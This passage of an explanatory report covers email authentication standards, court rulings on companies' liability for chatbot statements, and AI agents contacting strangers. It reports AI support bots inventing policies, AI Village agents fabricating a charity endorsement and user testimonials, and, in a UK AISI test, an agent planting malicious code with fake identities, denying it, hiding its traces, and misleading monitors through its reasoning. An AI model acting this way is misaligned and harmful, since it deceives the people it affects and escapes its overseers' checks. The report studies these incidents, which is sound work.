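Enforcement is higher in a smaller set of company domains. McCabe (2026), in *DMARC Has Been Public Since 2012*, checked 67,336 domains that the security firm CipherCue tracks and found that just under a third enforced DMARC. The other 68.4% had no DMARC record or did not enforce the one they had. Neither set represents all organisations. DMARCguard's much larger set probably includes many domains that hardly anyone uses for email, and McCabe cautions that CipherCue's is not a representative sample. Both companies also have a commercial interest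 in the subject. Still, most domains in both sets lack enforcement.

Of the domains in CipherCue's data that had a record, 42.5% used "none". McCabe describes this setting as a temporary stage that should typically last a few weeks, but many owners appear to have kept it. One likely reason is that moving to "reject" can block a company's own mail if the company has overlooked a billing system or a newsletter service. An agent that sends from outside the company's usual mail system is another sender it could overlook.

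Governments can quickly expand email authentication across their own domains. In 2017 the United States ordered federal civilian agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC and to set their DMARC policy to "reject". The share of those agencies using DMARC rose from about 14% to more than 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), and later passed 99%. A "reject" policy could not have stopped the FBI hoax, which came four years after the order, because the policy applies only to messages that fail authentication and the hoax emails passed.

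The standards are still changing. The current version of DMARC, which Herr and Levine edited, came out in May 2026. It replaced an informational document and put DMARC on the formal track to becoming an internet standard. Domain owners can now set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist, such as an invented refunds.example.com. They can also mark a policy as a test, which means receiving systems should apply the next milder one. The new version still does not cover lookalike domains, false display names or the content of messages.

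A successor to DKIM is at an earlier stage. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a design in which every system that passes on a message adds its own signature. A system that alters the message, such as a mailing list, also records the change so that the recipient's system can undo it and check the original signature. This should reduce the number of legitimate messages that fail authentication.

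DKIM2 is also meant to counter "replay", in which a criminal obtains one validly signed message and resends it to a huge number of people. Under the present standard, the signature stays valid no matter how many times the message is resent. DKIM2 signatures would include the address each system sent the message to, so a receiving system could detect a copy that arrived at a different address.

The November 2026 text is a working draft, and PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* reported in August that mailbox providers had not yet deployed DKIM2. DKIM2 would not change the DMARC results in the table above. Its additional signatures might reveal that a message had passed through an agent developer's servers, since every system that handles the message signs it. But they would not reveal this if the agent used an employee's mailbox directly, because the company's mail system would still be the first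 to sign.

### Whether authentication has failed

One could conclude from the FBI and Pennsylvania cases that email authentication has failed, and fraud losses support that view. The FBI recorded $3.046 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, according to Proofpoint. In this kind of fraud, criminals pose as an executive or a supplier, or take over a real account, to obtain payments. If the standards worked, one might expect losses to be much smaller after more than a decade of DMARC.

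But the standards had a narrower purpose. Herr and Levine state that DMARC can directly combat only "specific forms of exact-domain spoofing", meaning messages that use somebody else's real domain without permission. If the domain's owner enforces DMARC and the receiving system cooperates, such a message does not reach the inbox. The loss figure also covers lookalike domains and hijacked accounts, so it doesn't measure how well the standards stop forged domains. Adoption figures don't measure this either, because they count policies, not blocked forgeries.

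Some criminals have probably switched methods. The senders of the fake ServiceNow invoices, for instance, used a false display name instead of forging the companies' addresses. They may have done so because forging addresses had become harder, or because a false display name took less effort and worked well enough. Either way, the recipient had a visible clue that an exact forgery would not have given her.

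The damage from the FBI hoax came from treating an SPF and DKIM pass as evidence that the warning was true, which those standards were never meant to provide. A stronger complaint is that a pass makes a false message more dangerous. The hoax did get through spam filters because it passed, and this contributed to the panic. But without the standards it would still have arrived, along with any number of forgeries from people with no access to the FBI's systems.

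The checks also helped locate the fault. Because the hoax had valid FBI signatures, Spamhaus could quickly establish that the problem was in the FBI's own infrastructure, where only the FBI could fix it. Authentication helps in the same way when an agent makes a mistake. If the supplier's agent promises a refund in five days, the DKIM signature is good evidence that the promise came through the supplier's own mail system, and the supplier will find it hard to blame a forger.

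## Air Canada and Cursor: support systems that stated rules the company did not have

A company may try to blame its software for a false message when it can't blame a forger. No outsider had interfered with the support systems at Air Canada or Cursor. Air Canada tried something close to blaming the software in a dispute over a refund, and lost in February 2024. A year later, Cursor, a software company, had to disown a rule that its AI support system had made up.

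### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces part of the chatbot's answer, which stated that a passenger who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the website, which stated that the airline did not accept requests for the reduced rate after the trip.

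Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day. An employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars), but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38, then applied for the refund on November 17.

In February 2023 Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link to the correct page and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada would not pay, but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

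The Civil Resolution Tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia. Its member Christopher Rivers treated Moffatt's complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving somebody false information that costs them money. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. The information was untrue or misleading. It contradicted the airline's own web page.
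3. The airline had been negligent. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt had relied on the answer, and reasonably so. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. The reliance had caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers thought this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

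The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's reading of Air Canada's argument, though people often quote it as the airline's own. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, does so via a BBC article. Air Canada's actual argument was broader and even less plausible, since it would have excused the airline for its human employees' statements too.

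Rivers awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt had claimed $880, but Rivers added taxes and airport charges to the $380 fare, which reduced the difference. (The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour. The damages should have been $670.88.)

The decision gives other companies little guidance on how much care is enough. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system its chatbot was, and in November 2022 the chatbot may well not have used a language model. The airline also relied on terms in its contract with passengers but did not supply them, so Rivers never had to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the company.

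### "Sam" at Cursor

Moffatt knew the answer came from a chatbot, but some customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the startup Anysphere, thought they were writing to a person.

In April 2025, Cursor users found that switching computers logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who emailed customer support got a reply from "Sam" saying the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes one such email, in which Sam wrote that Cursor was designed for one device per subscription "as a core security feature". There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI system.

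A user posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, two forums popular with programmers, and the complaints spread quickly. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, then apologised on Reddit for the confusion and wrote that the company had no such policy and that the reply was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". The logouts came from a fault in how the software managed login sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

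It is unclear how many customers left. Goldman writes of "a wave of cancellations" but supports this only with reports of users cancelling, and eWeek mentions threats to cancel. The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), which reprints a New York Times article, says that some customers cancelled. None of these sources gives a number. Some who left may have been angrier about the logouts than about the email.

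Cursor now labels the AI replies that its support address sends, eWeek reports. The label addresses a separate complaint, that the company had let customers think Sam was human. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, made this complaint, writing that users hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human". Labeling Sam's reply as AI-written would not have made the rule it stated true. Cursor remained enthusiastic about automated support. By December 2025, an AI help desk was handling 80% of its employees' support tickets, according to Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*.

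### Why the customers had good reason to believe it

Moffatt was on Air Canada's real website, and Cursor's customers got replies from the company's real support address. Checking the sender would have revealed nothing wrong.

The content was believable too. Air Canada did offer bereavement fares, and real refund policies contain details like a 90-day limit and a named form. Many software companies limit the number of devices on a subscription. Cursor's customers even had evidence for the rule the AI system had invented, because a bug had just logged them out, as such a rule would require.

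Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed the link. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. That seems right. A customer who finds two contradictory rules on a company's website still has to ask the company which one applies, usually by contacting customer support, as Cursor's customers had done.

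Both messages came from the source they named, and both companies had authorised their systems to answer customers. But neither company had authorised the rule its system stated, and both rules were false. Customers could see only that the messages came from the named source.

### Who answers for the words

The law had to deal with employees who promise too much long before there were chatbots. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person's words can bind a company, even when she has broken its private instructions, if the company put her in a position where outsiders would reasonably assume that she can speak for it. For example, a hotel may have to honour the room rate a receptionist quotes even though the manager has forbidden discounts, as long as the guest didn't know that. The guest's assumption must come from something the hotel did, such as putting her behind the desk, so a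 stranger in the lobby who merely claims to work there can't bind the hotel.

A company publishes its support address, tells customers to write there and decides who or what replies. But in law an "agent" is a person or organisation that acts for another, and an AI agent is neither. Courts can avoid this problem by treating the software as the company's own means of communication, as Rivers did when he called the chatbot part of Air Canada's website.

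The legal route can affect what the customer gets. For example, the electricity supplier's AI agent promises a refund in five days, but the supplier takes thirty. If apparent authority applied and the promise was otherwise binding, the supplier would have to pay within five days. Under negligent misrepresentation, the customer could recover only what she lost by relying on the date, perhaps a bank charge for an overdrawn account, and only if the supplier had been careless. For Moffatt, the two routes would have led to much the same sum, because Rivers measured the loss against the reduced fare.

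A German court has since gone further than Rivers in explaining why a company is responsible for what its chatbot says. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) compares the two cases. The website chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither had completed the specialist training. A consumer association sued, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claims.

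Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that the website texts behind it contained no such claim, and that customers know AI makes mistakes. The court replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control what it told people. The company had shown this control after the complaint, when it easily had the chatbot changed to stop using the German word for a medical specialist. The judges also thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that a company that expected its customers to distrust a chatbot would be unlikely to install one.

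The Hamm court did not decide whether a company is also responsible for a false reply that a user provokes with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Another German court rejected a version of Air Canada's argument that the customer could have checked the link. In June 2026 it held Google liable for false claims in its AI search summaries and did not accept the defence that "users can check for themselves", as Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*. The claims were about two publishers, not Google's own rules, and Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* describes the order as a temporary injunction.

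A Chinese court reached the opposite result in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes how a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

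The Hangzhou court held that the chatbot was not the provider's agent, representative or messenger, and found no evidence that the provider had used it to communicate an intention to pay. It also held that the man could not reasonably rely on the promise because AI output is so uncertain. The court found that the provider had displayed conspicuous warnings and used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy, and that the man had suffered no actual harm.

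The systems' different purposes explain part of the conflict. Air Canada and Aesthetify put chatbots on their websites to answer questions about their own services. The Hangzhou provider ran an app that would discuss almost anything. Few people would expect that app to set the company's compensation policy, so there is less reason to hold the company to the app's output.

The courts disagree about whether people can reasonably rely on an AI system's answer when everybody knows that such systems make mistakes. The Hangzhou court counted this common knowledge against the user, and the Hamm court refused to. If other courts followed Hangzhou, even for support desks, a label like Cursor's could work against the customer. It would tell her that an AI system wrote the reply, but it would also let the company argue that she should not have believed it. She would have a stronger claim if she had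 received an unlabelled email from "Sam". Laws that require AI labels could have the same side effect.

### California's law on the autonomy defence

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, on October 13, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

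The wording covers both a company that uses an agent and the developer that supplies it, so neither can blame the software itself. They can still blame each other, because the law allows evidence about the fault of any other person or entity. A defendant can also argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that an earlier version would exclude such evidence. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences remained, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis.

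The law probably changes little in practice. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully, and its main example of an attempt was Air Canada, which lost. A customer in California still has to prove everything Moffatt had to prove, but the law saves her from arguing about whether software can be responsible for its own actions.

As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American ruling like those against Air Canada and Aesthetify. It suggests the two decisions may be part of a trend towards holding companies "strictly liable" for what their chatbots say, however careful the companies were. The cases don't quite support that. Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless, or at least had offered no evidence of care. The Hamm court ordered Aesthetify to stop making a false claim, which German courts can do without finding anyone at fault, and it did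 not award damages to a misled patient. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly might still win a case like Moffatt's.

### A rule aimed at outsiders

The United States also has a rule against false senders, but it addresses a different problem. The rule, issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took effect on April 1, 2024, and prohibits impersonating businesses, government bodies and their officials or agents. The FTC describes the usual offenders as people who misstate who they are, or falsely claim a connection with a company or government body, to get money or personal information (Federal Register, 2024). The rule lets the FTC seek civil penalties and makes it easier to recover victims' money, which a Supreme Court decision had made harder.

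The rule fits a fraudster who writes as a chief executive, or someone who uses an agent to pose as a charity's representative. It does not fit Cursor, because the emails came from the company they named, even though Sam was not a person. It does not fit Air Canada's chatbot for the same reason.

The FTC can act against a company's false statements about itself under its older, more general power over deceptive practices. It usually considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and matters to the consumer's decision. An invented refund policy could meet that test. But the impersonation rule was designed to stop people from posing as an organization, so it would not have helped anyone who got a wrong answer from the organization itself.

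### Whether liability is enough

If companies have to pay for what their systems tell customers, it may not matter much that customers can't detect the errors. The Senate committee gives two reasons for making people liable: it compensates the injured, and the prospect of paying encourages everyone to take care. There is also a good argument that liability supports trust in the sender. A customer who knows the company will make up any loss can sensibly believe messages from its support address without checking them, even if some are false.

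Moffatt's case shows how much work that takes. Moffatt kept a screenshot, exchanged emails with the airline over about three months and argued the case without a lawyer. The award came fifteen months after the flight. Many people would have given up when the airline first refused, or taken the $200 coupon.

This weakens the company's incentive to take care. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 100 passengers, each overpays by $650, and two pursue their claims to the end. The airline pays about $1,300 in damages and keeps the other $63,700. The real share of people who claim is unknown and surely varies, but as long as most don't, the company bears only a fraction of the harm.

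A consumer association can bring a lawsuit like the one against Aesthetify before any patient has come to harm, which avoids part of the problem. But somebody must still notice the false statement, and the remedy can be narrow. Aesthetify's changes stopped its chatbot from calling the directors specialists, but it could still misstate a price or the risks of a treatment.

Bad publicity led Cursor to correct the false rule within days, without a lawsuit. This happened because the same bug had hit many customers at once, and those customers were programmers who discuss problems on public forums. An agent that makes a different mistake in each email would not draw the same attention, since each customer would see only the mistake in her own email.

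Both ways of correcting an error depend on the customer discovering it. Moffatt did, because the airline refused a refund that its chatbot had promised. A false restriction is harder to discover than a false promise. A Cursor customer who believed Sam might have stopped using a second computer or paid for another subscription. She would have had no reason to complain, because the company had already answered her question.

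## AI Village and the UK AI Security Institute: agents that contacted strangers

The support systems at Air Canada and Cursor answered people who had contacted them. Other AI agents have sent unsolicited messages to strangers. A stranger has no past dealings with the sender, so the message itself has to contain a reason to believe it. In autumn 2025, several agents cited an endorsement that a charity had never given. In July 2026, an agent backed up its request with people it had made up.

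### A refusal that became an endorsement

Sage, an American nonprofit, runs AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals together. It began in April 2025 with four agents. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and they all talk in a group chat. The staff set up a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail, for each new agent (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*, 2026).

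According to AI Digest, the research initiative that launched the Village, the agents received the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" on October 20, 2025, and the goal of creating a popular daily puzzle game two weeks later. Over two weeks that autumn, four agents running Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025) reports that most of these emails contained falsehoods. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

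The Village records what its agents write, including their reasoning and their notes to themselves. Tekofsky could therefore follow one false claim from its origin:

1. Opus 4.1 built an online tool for checking whether somebody qualifies for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it.
2. Only one charity answered, the anti-poverty organisation Heifer International. Two of its representatives replied separately, one to Opus 4.1 and the other to Sonnet 4.5, and both refused.
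3. Opus 4.1 understood its refusal. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and concluded that somebody there had reviewed the tool.
4. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, which it called "social proof".
5. In emails to other charities, Sonnet 4.5 then wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and that a senior director there had tested it. It told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded. In fact another agent, OpenAI's o3, had done that.
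6. Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Sonnet 3.7 made much the same claim and added that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes.
7. Opus 4.1, which had read its own refusal correctly, ended up describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

Sonnet 4.5 still mentioned the refusal in its report to the other agents, but the emails left it out, and the recipients had no way to know about it.

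Opus 4.1 could have caught the mistake. The Village software shows each agent its own notes at every step, and Opus 4.1's notes contained both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the Claude agents' reasoning and suggests that they held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. That may be right, though a model's written reasoning does not necessarily include everything that influences its output. The false claim could mislead a charity deciding whether to try the tool, whether or not the agents meant to lie.

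The misreading of Heifer's reply also can't be the whole explanation, because the agents invented facts about the puzzle game too, without any such misunderstanding. Most of them were accurate at first and started making things up after about five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations were using the game, and Opus 4.1 that many teachers were. Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials and player numbers, and in its reasoning it described the numbers only as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Sonnet 4.5 claimed in its first emails to have followed a games channel "for years", although it had joined the Village only that September. Promotional emails usually mention satisfied users, and the agents seem to have mentioned some whether or not they had any.

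Models from other companies sent far fewer emails. OpenAI's GPT-5 sent seven, with the same false account of Heifer and other made-up endorsements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and o3 sent none. Tekofsky tentatively calls Gemini the most honest agent in the Village. But some of the Claude agents began inventing things late, so seven emails are too few to show that Gemini would have stayed accurate over dozens.

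The false endorsement relied on Heifer's reputation rather than the sender's. GiveDirectly could have asked Heifer about it, but Heifer received none of these emails and so had no reason to suspect that anyone was quoting it.

### The Christmas email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to "do random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank well-known programmers. After writing to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, it wrote to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way for computers to store text.

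Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the Village's public logs. The agent found Pike's address in the public records of a software project, then wrote and sent the email in about six minutes over several short sessions. The log entries that Willison published cover which fields the agent had filled in and whether the message had gone out, but not whether Pike would want it.

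The email came from claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org, was signed "Claude Opus 4.5, AI Village", and ended with a notice that the recipient was interacting with an AI system whose conversations are public by default. Its account of Pike's career was accurate. But Pike was still furious, and wrote on Bluesky, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He objected to the resources that AI companies consume, and to a machine thanking him for striving for simpler software.

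Two of the three questions about a message had good answers here, since the email came from the account it named and its contents were true. Whether it was authorised is less clear, because Sage had set the goal and supplied the account, but nobody there had approved an email to Pike. Even clear authorisation would not have made the email welcome. A thank-you note is worth something mainly because a person took the trouble to write it, and Pike could tell from the notice that no person had written this one.

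Willison made two criticisms. The first was that the Village had sent unsolicited email to real people without any human review. Tekofsky's article focused on the falsehoods in the autumn emails, which Willison thought missed the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes. Willison thought only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. The Pike email supports this, since it would have passed a fact-check.

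The second criticism concerned the sender's name. Some commenters were outraged that Anthropic would email people like this, but Anthropic had nothing to do with running the experiment. Their mistake is understandable, because the display name and the part of the address before the @ sign both identified the model, and the email never named Sage, the organization responsible for it. Somebody who wanted to complain could have followed the link to the Village's website, but a reader who looked only at the top of the message would have thought of the company that makes Claude.

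Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied to Willison on Twitter that the agents had email accounts so that the project could see how well they performed real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. Until recently the agents had emailed few people, and the team had not really considered what to do about it. The team had now changed the agents' instructions to rule out unsolicited emails. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but conceded that the team should probably have made the change during the poverty goal.

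At first Willison thought an instruction was a poor substitute for disabling the accounts. He then realised that the agents could use their computers to open a free email account elsewhere, so they would need the instruction even if the existing accounts were disabled.

### What the Village changed

By June 2026, the project had replaced the general ban with an approval step. Before an agent contacts a real person, it must submit the recipient and the text to the staff, who approve or refuse the request. Binksmith writes that the message should "provide substantial value to the human recipient". The team added this step because agents often overestimated that value or did not consider it. Agents need no approval to reply to people who wrote to them first, or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

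This would probably have stopped the email to Pike. It is less certain to catch a false endorsement, because a reviewer judging whether a charity might benefit from a tool could easily accept the sentence about Heifer. The system also depends on the agents' cooperation, since the staff tell them to ask before sending a message and not to send it if refused. The reviewers may also have more to read. In June the Village had more than 15 agents running four hours a day. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports 27 agents running eight hours a day.

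Other agents have also begun to write to strangers. In September 2026, Kgomo described in *When the Senders Are Machines* an email from "Christopher", an AI agent on a service called iLands. The email disclosed that its sender was an AI, criticised the marketing of a publishing tool and offered to write a memo about it. Kgomo could not tell whether a person had used software to contact him or the software had decided to do so, nor who would take responsibility if he answered. The same month, Tangermann reported in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that agents were begging for $20 and claiming that they would otherwise be shut down, and that some pretended to be children.

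### The invented reviewers

Unlike the Village and Christopher, an agent in a British government test hid that an AI was writing, and did so with a harmful aim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before and after companies release them. In late July 2026, it was measuring how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network.

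AISI ran the challenge 122 times. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected, or were meant to affect, real people and organisations. These occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
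| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the figure of nine runs for Mythos 5, or about one in five. This is not a general rate, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one connected line of activity.

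In the most serious case, Mythos 5 came across a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and apparently mistook it for part of the challenge. It proposed a change containing malicious code on GitHub, where the project's volunteers work. The project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, so the agent tried to persuade them to accept this one.

According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent created a second account that posed as another person and endorsed the change. It also emailed both of the project's maintainers under made-up identities. When an outsider warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, and its second account claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification". AISI adds that the agent edited its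 earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

One agent was behind both accounts, so their agreement did not give the maintainer an independent second opinion. The invented conversation in the fake ServiceNow emails worked similarly, but an accounts clerk could at least check by phoning her chief executive. A maintainer who doubted a stranger on GitHub could ask only the account itself. The account's lack of history would prove little, since open-source projects depend on contributions from strangers.

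The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance. In the GitHub case, people inspected the code instead of relying on the number of supporters. This works less well for a claim about a charity or a refund policy, because such a claim contains nothing to inspect.

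The Village's emails made false claims about Heifer, but anyone could trace the sender. Within a day of Pike's complaint, critics had identified the project, and one of its creators had answered them and changed the agents' instructions. The maintainer's supposed correspondents, by contrast, had no employer to complain to and no reputation to lose. AISI discovered the activity on July 28, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, and only because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped the tests within about an hour, and later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

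### How much the test conditions explain

AISI warns against reading too much into the incident. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses, to measure the most they could do. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty task prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits. The public cannot buy the models in this configuration, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

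Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute took a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026): "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried about the models. He pointed out that agents from several developers had taken unauthorised routes when doing so looked useful, even though the companies have enormous financial incentives to prevent it.

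Mitchell's explanation accounts for the hacking better than for the invented people, whom nobody had asked for. The five other models attempted nothing of the kind in 44 runs with the same internet access. In some runs, Mythos 5 also went out of bounds even though it had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. The conditions made the deception possible, but they do not explain why one model did nearly all of it.

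### Whether the agent knew the people were real

In August, AISI could not determine whether Mythos 5 had understood that it was writing to real people. Hacking challenges are mostly fictional, so an agent might sincerely believe that a maintainer is part of the fiction. AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of this question on October 23, 2026, after sharing transcripts and findings. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Because AISI had run the test and Anthropic had made the model, AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for its own review.

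Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent proposed its malicious change and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

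With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people.

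Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found all supported the conclusion that let the model continue, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning".

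One weakness of the experiment is that the maintainer in the replays really was simulated. A model that said so was correct, however poor its reasons, and may have noticed signs it did not mention. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that some models sometimes suspected a simulation, and they excluded GPT-6 Astra because it did so too often. They believe their main findings about Mythos 5 still hold. The mismatch between its answers and its actions supports this view, since a model that was sure the maintainer was fictional should have said so when asked.

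Opus 4.1 similarly advertised Heifer's support even though it had kept a note of Heifer's refusal. The causes may differ, but in both cases the agent had access to the correct information and sent the message anyway. Any safeguard that relies on asking an agent whether its message is honest or harmless can therefore fail, because the agent may answer correctly and still send the message. An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed an earlier incident of the same kind, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

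The researchers also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of trials, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's later models tried this in at most 1% of trials, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested. The researchers therefore could not tell whether these models had become more honest or had recognised the test.

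## Assistants that sent from people's own accounts in 2026

The agent in AISI's test had to invent supporters because nobody on GitHub knew it. An assistant connected to someone's own mailbox doesn't need to, because its messages carry the name of a person the recipients already know. During 2026, several people reported that an assistant had sent something from their account, or posted something at work, without their approval. The evidence for these reports varies widely, and some were exaggerated as people repeated them.

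### An email from Instinct

Instinct, a personal AI assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology, was available by invitation only in August 2026. Users text it requests, and it can manage their inboxes, keep their calendars and book their travel. *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table*, a blog post by the privacy software company Captain Compliance, collects early testers' X posts about the assistant. Some testers were delighted, including one who wrote that it "feels like magic".

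Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote that Instinct had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". She told the assistant that it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email.

This is a first-hand account by a named person who had no obvious reason to invent it. She called the email innocuous, which she probably wouldn't have done if she had wanted to make Instinct look bad. But the passage that Captain Compliance quotes doesn't include the email's recipient or subject, or what she had asked Instinct to do beforehand. *Incident 1674* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the event to August 21 and lists only one source, a TechCrunch news article.

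Spear Street Technology did not respond to TechCrunch before the article came out. According to the AI Incident Database, the company later said it took the testers' security concerns seriously and had changed the product to block certain actions. This response does not confirm Stanton's story, but the company was raising $250 million at the time and would have had good reason to correct a false one.

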